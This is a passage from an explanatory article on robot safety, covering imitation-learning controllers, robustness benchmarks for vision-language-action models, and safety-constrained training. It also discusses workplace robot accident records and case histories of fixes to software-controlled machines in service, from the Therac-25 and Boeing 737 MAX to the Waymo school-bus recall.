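Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Developers train a first controller on demonstrations and let it run. An expert then labels the situations it got into with the movement it should have made. The developers add these corrections to the data, retrain and repeat, so the training data comes to include situations the robot reaches when it strays from the demonstrations.

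If correcting one error now takes at most u extra steps, the expected total is about εTu, which grows in proportion to T instead of its square. With u at 5, the robot in the example makes about one bad movement per reach instead of 19. For this guarantee to apply, the error rate must hold in the situations that the robot itself gets into, which may be harder than the expert's. The learning method must also do well on the whole growing collection of data, and the expert must be able to recover from the robot's errors in a few steps.

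DAgger depends on the robot being able to recover from its mistakes, which is a problem for safety. A robot can correct a crooked grip in a few steps, but it can't undo the injury from dropping a box on someone's foot. DAgger also requires letting a partly trained robot make mistakes, which is acceptable in an empty laboratory but not in a busy aisle.

### What happens when the camera moves?

A controller can also fail because the scene differs from the one in its training data. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LIBERO-Plus* by changing one thing at a time in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They moved or tilted the camera, started the arm in a different pose, altered the lighting, moved objects or added new ones, reworded the instruction, changed the background and degraded the images. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for five of the ten VLA models they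 tested.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

Some of the changes tilted the camera by only two to ten degrees, as a knock to its bracket might, while others moved it to twice its original distance. Models with a second camera on the robot's wrist performed better, since the wrist view stayed the same.

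Several models coped with extra objects on the table but failed when the target had moved, which suggests that they had partly memorised where to reach. When the instruction was changed to name a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models often still reached for the original one. Combining two changes hurt performance more than their separate effects would predict. This matters because a robot that moves to a new building faces different lighting, shelves and layout all at once.

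These results are evidence that a controller's behaviour can change abruptly outside its training conditions, but they don't measure how often it would hurt someone. A failed grasp or a robot that stops moving is harmless, but an arm that reaches to the same position as before could hit a person who is now standing there.

Fei and colleagues then retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs that included such changes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, a strong result with no change to the hardware, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. The same automated process generated the training runs and the test scenes, so even the camera result may overstate the benefit of retraining.

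Later models have closed much of this gap without training on the changes. Under the benchmark's official rule, which *DIVA* (2026) sets out, developers train only on the standard demonstrations and then run each of 10,030 altered tasks once. In May 2026 *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reported 66.0 per cent success with new starting poses, using a model that describes movements relative to its current camera view instead of in fixed coordinates. By October *ΔWAM* (2026) had reached 96.2 per cent after training on the official demonstrations. Better design therefore improved results more than 20,000 extra runs had, so the data can't fully explain the earlier failures.

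Moving the camera still causes many failures. The *ΔWAM* model succeeded in 98.2 per cent of unchanged tasks and 87.8 per cent of altered ones overall, but only 60.9 per cent of those with a moved camera, where its best competitor reached about 76 per cent. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model whose success rate fell from 88.6 to 9.8 per cent. These figures may even understate how much models rely on a fixed viewpoint, because models can use the undisturbed wrist camera as a shortcut, as *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes.

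### Can developers train a robot to be safe?

Most of these models learned only to finish tasks. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added safety to the training. A simulated robot in furnished rooms had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in sequence. Training penalised it for, among other things, getting stuck in a corner, hitting an obstacle it had seen earlier, damaging fragile things near its target, knocking down a precariously placed object or touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove.

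Training then maximised the expected reward for the task, subject to a limit b on the expected total cost. In practice the algorithm maximises

reward − λ × cost,

where λ acts as a price on violations. The price rises while the average cost is above b and falls when it is below. The team set b at 20 per cent of the cost that FLaRe, an existing method that rewards only task success, had settled at. This table compares the two.

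| Simulated task | Success, FLaRe | Success, safety-trained | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, the score for unsafe behaviour fell by 83.58 per cent, and success rose slightly. On impossible tasks, the robot's unsafe-behaviour score averaged 2.2, against 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept colliding with things. This is good evidence that safety training can remove a large share of unsafe behaviour without making a robot useless.

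The hazards in the training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues used the same training method in simple single rooms without deliberately placed hazards, the safety cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, and the success rate fell from 86.5 to 64.5 per cent.

On the hardest task, the robot still had a considerable average cost of about eight per attempt. Recolouring the scenes, which makes nothing in them more dangerous, raised that to 15.3, and raised the cost of picking up an object from 0.4 to 1.8. The limit also applies to the average, so a limit of 2 permits 99 attempts with no cost and one with a cost of 200, although the worst attempts did become far milder in these tests. *VLSA* makes a related criticism, that such training treats safety as a soft objective and has no mechanism for enforcing a boundary while the robot is working.

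The listed hazards also did not include a person. The team ran the pick-up task on a real two-armed robot and reported that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they provided a description and videos, not failure rates.

Newer methods have reduced the violations further. *ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces the single penalty with an estimate, learned from images, of the situations from which the robot can still avoid a violation. It trains the robot to pursue the task while a violation is easily avoidable, and to recover when one is close to becoming unavoidable. Across five benchmarks, this reduced measured violations by an average of 57 per cent compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) used safety labels on a model's runs to train it towards the safer ones, which raised the share of safe runs on one group of tasks from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent.

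That leaves about nine unsafe runs in a hundred. If each run took a minute, a robot working continuously would commit five or six violations an hour. By comparison, a stop function at performance level d may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours. The two figures measure different things, since many violations are trivial and a failed stop may not injure anyone, but the gap is so large that a safety-trained model is still far from being able to replace such a function.

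A low cost can also be misleading. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which retested the SafeVLA models, warns that it may only mean that the attempt ended before the robot reached its goal. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 200 simulated household tasks with explicit safety rules, such as closing a jar before lifting it, and used a program to check every step against the rules. Models not trained on these tasks looked about 80 per cent safe, but mostly because they often never touched anything.

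The team then trained the models on demonstrations that completed the task and obeyed the rules. After this training, π0.5 touched the objects in 84 per cent of runs, up from 41, and broke a rule in 21 per cent of those runs, down from 54. Its violation rate over all runs fell only from 22.3 to 17.5 per cent, because it touched the objects in about twice as many runs. For π0, the overall rate rose from 16.7 to 23.8 per cent, even though it broke rules less often when it touched the objects. A warehouse owner could likewise see more accidents after an update that makes a robot more capable, even if each movement is safer.

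### Why dangerous events are missing from the data

Suppose a person falls into a robot's path once in every 10,000 hours of operation. A developer with 1,000 hours of recordings has about a 90 per cent chance of having no examples of this, and would need about a million hours to collect a hundred. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night could record that much in about six weeks, but the people in those hundred examples would have fallen in front of robots not yet trained to respond.

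Demonstrations make the shortage worse because people steering a robot try to avoid near misses, and developers tend to discard the runs that go wrong. Peng and colleagues kept only the safe and successful runs, 8,000 in total. The controller can copy good behaviour from these runs, but they contain no examples of recovering from a bad situation, the gap DAgger was meant to fill.

Simulation can provide training data on dangerous events without injuring anyone, and a computer can repeat a simulated fall thousands of times. However, the robot also learns any errors in how the simulator models physics and people. Contact is especially hard to simulate. In collision measurements by Svarny and colleagues, the robot's apparent mass was sometimes five times the calculated value, and a controller trained on the calculated value would learn to push too hard. Simulated workers also do only what someone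 thought to program. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids dangerous trials on real hardware by using a video model to predict the results of each action, including collisions, but that model has to learn from data too.

Developers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality. Before moving to their real robot, Zhang and colleagues tuned the simulator to match the arm's motion and converted camera images into object positions, so that the controller did not have to process unfamiliar images. Few teams have measured how well safety results in simulation carry over to real robots. Peng and colleagues did so with three models, running 30 attempts in simulation and 30 on a physical arm in each of twelve matched settings. Success rates in simulation and on the arm tended to rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.91), although they were not necessarily equal. Rates of safety violations showed almost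 no correlation (0.09). The same kinds of accident occurred in both, such as one model repeatedly knocking an object over before opening a drawer, but the simulator did not predict how often they would happen on the arm.

With only twelve settings, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6 by the usual approximation. The physical scenes also matched the simulated ones only roughly, and a human operator judged the real violations while a program judged the simulated ones. The result means that a developer who has reduced violations by 80 per cent in simulation can't assume the same reduction in a warehouse, but it doesn't prove that simulation is useless for estimating harm.

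### Does more data close the gap?

Peng and colleagues also trained π0.5 on 8, 20, 32 and 40 demonstrations per task. When the robot had to take an object out of a cluttered group, it never broke a safety rule, and more demonstrations mainly helped it finish the task. When it had to put an object into a drawer or cabinet without knocking anything over, training reduced violations, but the share of runs that were both safe and successful stayed near zero regardless of the number of demonstrations. Adding the safety rule to the instruction helped with the jars, but with stacking it helped some models and harmed others.

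The test used only forty demonstrations, one model and two kinds of task, so a much larger collection might still succeed. The team's explanation is that the robot needs different data, with near-failures, recoveries and other safe ways of approaching an object. The earlier experiments fit that explanation fairly well. Training on runs with a moved camera helped most when the camera moved, and training in rooms with hazards produced a more careful robot than training in rooms without them.

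This is encouraging for known hazards, because developers can stage them. A hazard nobody has thought of is unlikely to be in the new data, and a test drawn from the same data won't reveal that it is missing.

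## How much does safety depend on where the robot works and who is near it?

A dangerous movement hurts someone only if they are within reach. Suppose the warehouse robot swings its arm wildly once in every 100 hours and works 4,000 hours a year, which makes 40 swings a year. If it works behind a fence, and someone is within reach with the power on for only two hours a year, each swing has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening while they are there. The owner can expect a swing with someone in reach about once in fifty years. If the same robot, running the same software, works in a crowd with somebody in reach half the time, the owner can expect one twenty times a year, which is a thousand times as often.

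This calculation assumes that wild swings are no more likely when people are close. That is often false for factory robots, because people tend to go inside the fence when something has already gone wrong.

### A kick at a public show

In June 2026 newspapers reported that a humanoid robot had kicked a boy of about six at an amusement park in Urumqi, in north-western China. The fullest account is *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), from the Hong Kong news outlet Sing Tao Headline. The robot, a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, was performing kung fu with children and parents gathered closely around it. It kept moving forward as it punched and kicked, then turned and side-kicked the boy in the body. He doubled over and could not stand up. A parent later said the boy was all right but the staff had not reacted at all.

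It is unclear who or what was controlling the robot. The parents complained that staff were operating it and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Spanish-language service of Russia's state broadcaster, RT. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) describes a programmed routine and reports that the boy had leaned in close. Both accounts could be true if an employee started a stored routine by remote control. *Βίντεο* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek report, notes that nobody has established what caused the movement.

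A barrier a few metres from the robot would have kept the boy out of reach whether the robot was running a stored routine, controlled by a human operator or acting autonomously, provided that the barrier also stopped the robot from advancing on the crowd. A stored routine runs the same way whether or not a child is in front of the robot, and a human operator can easily misjudge the reach of a spinning leg. An autonomous controller would have had to detect the boy and cancel the kick in time. Software could have helped by keeping the robot near the centre of its carpet, but not if children could walk onto it.

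Other performances have gone wrong in similar ways. Lim mentions a G1 that injured a child with its arm while dancing at a festival in Shanxi province in March. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) describes a robot that fell over at a school sports day and kept kicking among the performers.

Safety also depends on who is near the robot. Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons, without saying who measured it. That is well under the 280 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a brief impact to the chest, but that limit is based on adults and is a poor guide to what a six-year-old's abdomen can withstand.

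Humanoids in factories usually work under very different conditions. Agility's robots at an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage, according to Mint. In mid-2026 the makers said they knew of nobody seriously hurt, which is consistent with the kick in Urumqi because the boy was not seriously injured. But a cage would prevent serious injuries even if the robots' software were mediocre, so the makers could have the same record either way.

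Using a robot in a dangerous workplace can also improve safety. Noble Machines, a Californian company developing a humanoid for mines, factories and construction sites, argues that sending a robot instead of a person to work beside toxic chemicals or heavy machinery is itself a safety measure. The argument is fair where the robot replaces the person, but weaker if someone has to stand next to it.

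### What accident records show

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) searched a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) used severe-injury reports from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined insurance claims, 85 per cent of which involved no more than a week off work.

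| Records | Total | Fixed robots | Mobile robots | Type unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 1992–2017 (Layne) | 41 | 34 | 7 | 0 |
| Severe US accidents, 2015–2022 (Sanders and colleagues) | 77 | 54 | 23 | 0 |
| Ohio injury claims, 2001–2020 (Suresh and colleagues) | 1,076 | 937 | 64 | 75 |

In the accidents that Sanders and colleagues studied, fixed robots mainly amputated fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. A software change that helped a mobile robot avoid people's feet would do little to protect someone reaching into a fixed robot's gripper.

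In at least 24 of the 41 deaths Layne studied, someone was doing maintenance on the robot. The type of maintenance is recorded for 17 of these deaths, and in 12 of them the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Such work often has to be done within the robot's reach, as Grainger College of Engineering's *Robotics Safety* points out. In 1984 Layne's agency, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), investigated the death of a worker who was struck by a die-casting robot's arm after he entered its enclosure without shutting off the power.

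The number of people hurt inside a guarded area is harder to establish. Only ten of Layne's descriptions mention an enclosure or safety curtain, and a mention does not show that the victim was inside. In Ohio, 150 claims involved a caged robot and 336 an uncaged one, but the other 590 had too little information to tell. The share of claims involving caged robots could therefore be anywhere from 14 to 69 per cent.

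Fences keep passers-by away, but a mechanic has to go inside them. The main protection there is lockout, in which the mechanic isolates the power and padlocks the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. A pause in software is a poor substitute, because the next sensor signal may end it. Layne describes a worker who was removing debris from a stationary laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed him.

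Some of the Ohio injuries had little to do with how the robot moved. In 202 claims the robot had no power, and 222 involved overexertion and similar strain, for example from lifting robot parts. The two groups may overlap, but better control software could hardly have prevented most of the injuries in either group.

### Why old accidents say little about new robots

None of these records gives a rate of harm. The number of deaths in Layne's data stayed at seven to nine in each period of about five years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot may well have fallen, but calculating the rate would require the number of robots in American workplaces and the hours people spent near them. In Ohio, annual claims fell by 51 per cent over twenty years. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have contributed, but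 they could not calculate rates either because they lacked reliable employee numbers.

The counts are also uncertain. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the word "robot" include an employee who died of natural causes. Layne removed irrelevant cases by hand, but believes the search missed some relevant ones. Better record-keeping may also explain why maintenance appears in 42 per cent of the earlier deaths and 73 per cent of the later ones.

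Most of the robots in Layne's study were traditional industrial machines. *Working Safely with Robot Workers* (Murashov, Hearl and Howard, 2016) notes that most such robots cannot sense their surroundings, which is why factories keep people away from them. Suresh and colleagues put 76 per cent of the Ohio claims in a "collaborative" category, but they defined it by tasks such as welding and material handling, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the injuries involved modern robots built to work beside people. The records don't separate learned controllers from programmed ones, and a humanoid sold in 2026 differs from a 1990s welding arm in weight, balance and the people around it.

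Workplace records also leave out the public. A child kicked by a robot at an American amusement park would appear in none of the three datasets, because he is not an employee. If robots move from factories to shops and homes, more people could get hurt even as these statistics improve.

### Can a robot cause harm when nothing has failed?

The robot in Urumqi may have done exactly what it was programmed to do. ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, addresses this kind of danger under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It covers systems that become dangerous even though every part works as designed, so it does not cover a snapped brake cable.

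The standard attributes such dangers to insufficiencies in the design. The specification may omit a case, such as a person lying in the road, or a component may have a limitation, such as a camera that low sun can blind. An insufficiency can remain harmless for years until a triggering condition occurs, such as low sun in the camera's case. The standard also covers misuse that the designers could reasonably have foreseen.

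Developers can deal with known hazardous situations by improving the design or restricting where the system operates. They have to search for unknown ones through analysis, testing and experience in service. Nobody can list every situation on a public road, so ISO 21448 aims to make the remaining risk from both kinds acceptably small. The same reasoning applies to warehouses, although the standard was not written for them.

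Suppose the warehouse robot is travelling at 1.0 metre a second towards a worker who is walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second, and it reacts when she is 1.2 metres away. On dry concrete it stops with ten centimetres to spare. If the roof leaks and the wet floor doubles the braking time, the robot reaches the worker half a second after its scanner detects her, still moving at 0.5 metres a second. The scanner, the software and the brakes would all pass inspection. The robot is outside its operating domain, which specified a dry floor, but it has no sensor that measures wetness.

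Another worker is crouching beside a low shelf. The perception software was trained on few examples of crouching people and labels her as a box. The robot keeps a metre away from people but is allowed to pass thirty centimetres from a box without slowing down. As it arrives, she stands up and steps backwards. The robot needs half a second to stop, and she covers the thirty centimetres in less time than that.

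Shiny plastic wrap on a pallet can cause errors in a robot's laser scanner, because wrap at an angle can deflect a pulse of light like a mirror. Either no reflection comes back, or the pulse returns after also bouncing off something else, which makes the calculated distance too long. If the software treats a missing reflection as open floor, the robot drives into the pallet and may push it onto someone on the other side.

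All three problems have a possible remedy in software and another in the building.

| Condition | Software change | Change to the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Wet floor | Slow down after the wheels slip | Mend the roof and lay a floor that grips when wet |
| Crouching worker | Keep a metre away from every unidentified object | Keep robots out of aisles while people use the low shelves |
| Reflective wrap | Slow down wherever reflections are missing | Buy matt wrap |

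The software changes would work in any warehouse, but they make the robot slower even when there is no danger. For example, a long, empty aisle may also return no reflections, so the robot would move very slowly along it. Matt wrap doesn't slow the robot, but it stops protecting people if somebody orders the wrong kind of wrap.

### Changing the surroundings

The Texas Department of Insurance advises employers to separate people from active robots unless the work requires them to collaborate. The surest way to do this is a fence with an interlocked gate, which works no matter how badly the software fails, as long as the fence can withstand the robot and anything it might throw. But a fenced robot can't carry boxes down an aisle where people work.

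As a compromise, a warehouse can mark some aisles for robots only and give people fixed places to cross, so that robots need to slow down only at the crossings. But a painted line does not stop somebody in a hurry, and a robot whose safety depends on people staying behind the line risks repeating the Urumqi accident.

Fixed sensors address a problem that no program on the robot can solve. If a robot needs 1.1 metres to stop and a worker steps out from behind a rack 0.8 metres ahead, it can't stop in time, because its scanner can't see through the rack. The robot could crawl past every corner, but its trips would take considerably longer. A ceiling sensor could instead detect the worker three metres before she reaches the corner, which gives the robot almost two seconds of warning. According to Mint, FORT Robotics sells controllers and software that combine readings from several sources, including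 a person's location and pose. A robot that relies on a ceiling sensor also depends on the radio link between them, so it should slow down whenever the sensor's messages stop arriving.

After investigations of injuries involving newer kinds of robots, CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* suggested having workers wear radio tags that warn when they are too close, training operators better, and having a second person keep watch. Training may matter most for people who are new to a site. Temporary-employment agencies accounted for 114 of the Ohio claims, and 98 of those came from people placed in factories. Suresh and colleagues note that temporary workers often know the workplace less well and receive too little training. However, the data don't include the number of temporary workers, so they can't show whether these workers were injured more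 often than permanent staff.

### Homes and streets

These measures suit factories, where an employer controls the building and can tell people what to do, but some makers plan to sell humanoids for homes, where people won't fence off the areas the robot works in. The owner may read the instructions, but a toddler or a visiting grandparent won't have read them. The floor gets wet every day, and people crouch, lie down and lean mirrors against walls. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology as humanoids moved out of controlled industrial settings.

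A few of the measures carry over to homes and public roads. A family can shut the kitchen door while the robot loads the dishwasher, or let it work when everyone is out. A driverless-car company can't train pedestrians or keep the road dry, but it can choose which roads to use and when, as Waymo has done by limiting its freeway driving. It can also have remote assistants advise a stuck car.

Where a robot has fewer protections around it, safety depends more on its software and its body, and these are also the places where unforeseen conditions are most common. A cautious maker could program the arm for the worst case, but at the Panda arm's worst-case limit of 0.10 metres a second, reaching half a metre into a dishwasher would take five seconds. Even that limit assumes contact with an adult's face, and a maker would need separate evidence for a child's.

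## Have software fixes made machines in service safe?

When a machine in service turns out to be dangerous, its maker often tries a software change first, and people learn whether it worked only by using the machine again. The fullest public records of such repairs come from medicine, aviation and road transport, where companies have to report defects to regulators. Although radiotherapy machines and airliners are not robots, software in both controls enough energy to kill someone, so their makers faced problems that a robot maker would face too.

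### A radiotherapy machine that lost its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built it, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

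AECL's earlier Therac-20 could also produce both kinds of beam. It could run without its computer, which only added convenience, and independent circuits and mechanical interlocks protected against wrong settings regardless of what the program did. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for this protection and did not duplicate all the interlocks. A single programmer wrote the code over several years, building on the program from an even older model.

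The company analysed the new machine's safety in March 1983. It estimated a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong type of beam. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. The company had excluded programming errors from the analysis and assumed that a computer goes wrong only through faulty components or random disturbances such as electrical noise.

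The code contained at least two serious mistakes. One was a race condition. The code ran several tasks at once, and these shared data in memory without proper coordination, so the result could depend on which task finished first. According to the news site BTW Media, if an operator quickly corrected the beam type and energy, the screen could show the correction while the machine was still set up for something else. This caused the overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas.

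The other mistake was in a counter that could hold only the numbers 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returned it to zero, and at zero the program could skip a check on the position of the equipment that shapes the beam. The skipped check led to the second overdose at a clinic in Yakima, Washington. Nobody has established how the software contributed to the first three accidents.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL wrongly blamed a small position switch, changed it, and told users in September that the machine was now safer. Four of the six overdoses happened after that. When the Yakima clinic reported its first suspected overdose, AECL replied that an overdose was impossible. It gave the Tyler hospital the same answer in March 1986 and suggested an electrical problem in the building. The hospital found no such problem and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four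 days later the machine overdosed another patient, and the first software error was found only after that. Correcting that error could not have prevented the second Yakima overdose, which happened nine months later.

Others had asked for more than a repaired switch. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor to measure the position of the turntable, the rotating part that carries the beam equipment. In November 1985 Canada's radiation-protection authority asked AECL for additional hardware interlocks as well as software changes. AECL revised its correction plan five times, finishing in July 1987. The resulting design changes included hardware safeguards against software errors. For half of 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian counterpart advised hospitals not to use the machine for routine treatment.

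The strongest evidence in this history comes from the older Therac-20, which contained the same programming error that caused the deaths at Tyler. This became known only after the Therac-25 accidents, because the Therac-20's interlocks had prevented any injury. The same error had run both with and without interlocks, which is closer to a controlled experiment than accident records usually come. The two machines differed in other ways, but it is hard to see which other difference could have stopped the beam.

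Leveson and Turner see remedies in software as well as hardware. They note that programmers can build protection against software errors into the software itself, and that rewriting a messy program from scratch may be safer than repairing it. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), an account by a medical physicist, also blames an obscure error message and the machine's failure to shut itself down permanently after detecting that something was badly wrong. Better software could have corrected both. Leveson and Turner expect every complex program to contain another error, and they reject repairing errors one at a time, since AECL did that and the machine remained dangerous.

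A hardware backup doesn't help much if it relies on the program it is supposed to guard against. In *The Therac-25*, a later retrospective, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

### What put the Boeing 737 MAX back in the air?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor on the nose indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, and a program called MCAS then pushed the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so the program was a software fix for a physical problem. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

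Unlike the Therac-25 accidents, the MCAS accidents happened with software that did what its specification required, and the mistake was in the specification. Leveson and Turner had pointed out in 1993 that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit something or mishandle certain conditions, rather than from coding errors.

After the first crash the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots of the emergency procedure for unwanted nose-down movements while Boeing worked on new software. The second aircraft crashed before Boeing had finished. Regulators then grounded the fleet, and the FAA allowed it to fly again only in November 2020. Its conditions combined several kinds of change:

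| Condition for returning to service | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors, acts once per event and never pushes harder than pilots can counteract | Software |
| Displays warn pilots when the sensors disagree | Software |
| Wires that control the horizontal tail run further apart | Wiring |
| Crews use revised emergency checklists | Procedure |
| Pilots complete new training, including simulator sessions | Training |
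| Airlines test the sensors and make a check flight in each aircraft | Inspection |

The new MCAS addressed the direct cause of both crashes. The wiring change dealt with a separate hazard found during the review, a short circuit that could move the tail without a command from MCAS. No version of MCAS could have removed that hazard. The training and checklists prepared pilots for failures that remained possible. Because airlines introduced all these measures together, the later safety record can't show how safe the aircraft would have been with the new software alone.

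### How did an update make driverless cars pass school buses?

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on a folding arm. Other drivers generally have to stop when the bus displays them, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, approached a school bus from a side street in Atlanta. According to the *ODI Resume* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, the car stopped, then turned in front of the bus, passed close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA issued the document to open an evaluation.

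Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces a fault around school buses to a software release of 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved a car on if the software classified it as blocking a priority vehicle, such as a school bus. The feature had caused no known trouble around school buses before the release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting correctly for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

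Waymo found the cause in October, when its engineers analysed a rise in such incidents. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software gave staying stopped for a bus priority over moving out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. In December it filed a formal recall covering 3,067 driving systems, none of which needed further work by then.

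Waymo completed this repair quickly, updating the last car eight weeks after the first event it knew of. The installation took twelve days. Waymo also described a specific cause that fits the timing of the incidents and the remedy, which AECL could not do for most of the Therac-25's history.

### Did the fix work?

The school district in Austin, Texas, soon thought that Waymo's software update had not stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses. In November the district's lawyer wrote that the cars had committed five violations since Waymo reported the update in a letter of 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel, and Waymo refused. When the company announced a software recall, it called its fixes sufficient, according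 to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix. Waymo was still installing the update for most of the time between 5 November and 20 November, when the lawyer wrote, so some of the cars involved may have been running the old program. Later violations are harder to explain this way. In early December Waymo took two cars to a car park in Austin, where the district supplied seven buses from different makers for four hours of tests. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 in all.

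One of the January incidents had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children in Austin. Its software sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

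The November update could not have prevented a wrong answer from a person. A different software change might have stopped the car from acting on that answer, such as a rule that the car stays put whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant replies. But the company employs assistants partly because cameras misread things, and under such a rule a false detection would leave the car stuck. Less than six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what criteria its software and assistants use to decide that a car may proceed past a stopped bus.

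Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo car moved. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident its cars performed better around school buses than people do. Cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 violations a year. Only a tiny share involve Waymo, but its cars are also only a tiny share of those in the city. A fair comparison requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that figure. Even a car that is better than the average driver can have a fault that its maker has failed to repair.

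On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, numbered RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the remedy had been adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, though the total was not public. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that NHTSA also wants to determine what caused the later incidents.

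A majority of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the update, but without the dates and the amount of driving, that could reflect either a fairly good fix or a useless one. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. Suppose the count continued for a whole year afterwards, or roughly 36 weeks with school in session. If the fix had cut weekly incidents by 70 per cent, there would still have been 10.8 afterwards for every nine before. If it had achieved nothing, 80 per cent of the incidents would have come afterwards. But if the count stopped at the end of January, after only about eight more school weeks, a majority would mean that weekly incidents had increased.

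The regulator also counts incidents that the fault Waymo repaired did not cause. Its letter of December 2025 covered every case of a Waymo car passing a bus with its stop arm out, whatever the reason. That includes the incident with the remote assistant, which had nothing to do with the August release. Waymo could therefore have repaired the original fault perfectly and still have a car pass a bus and endanger the children getting off.

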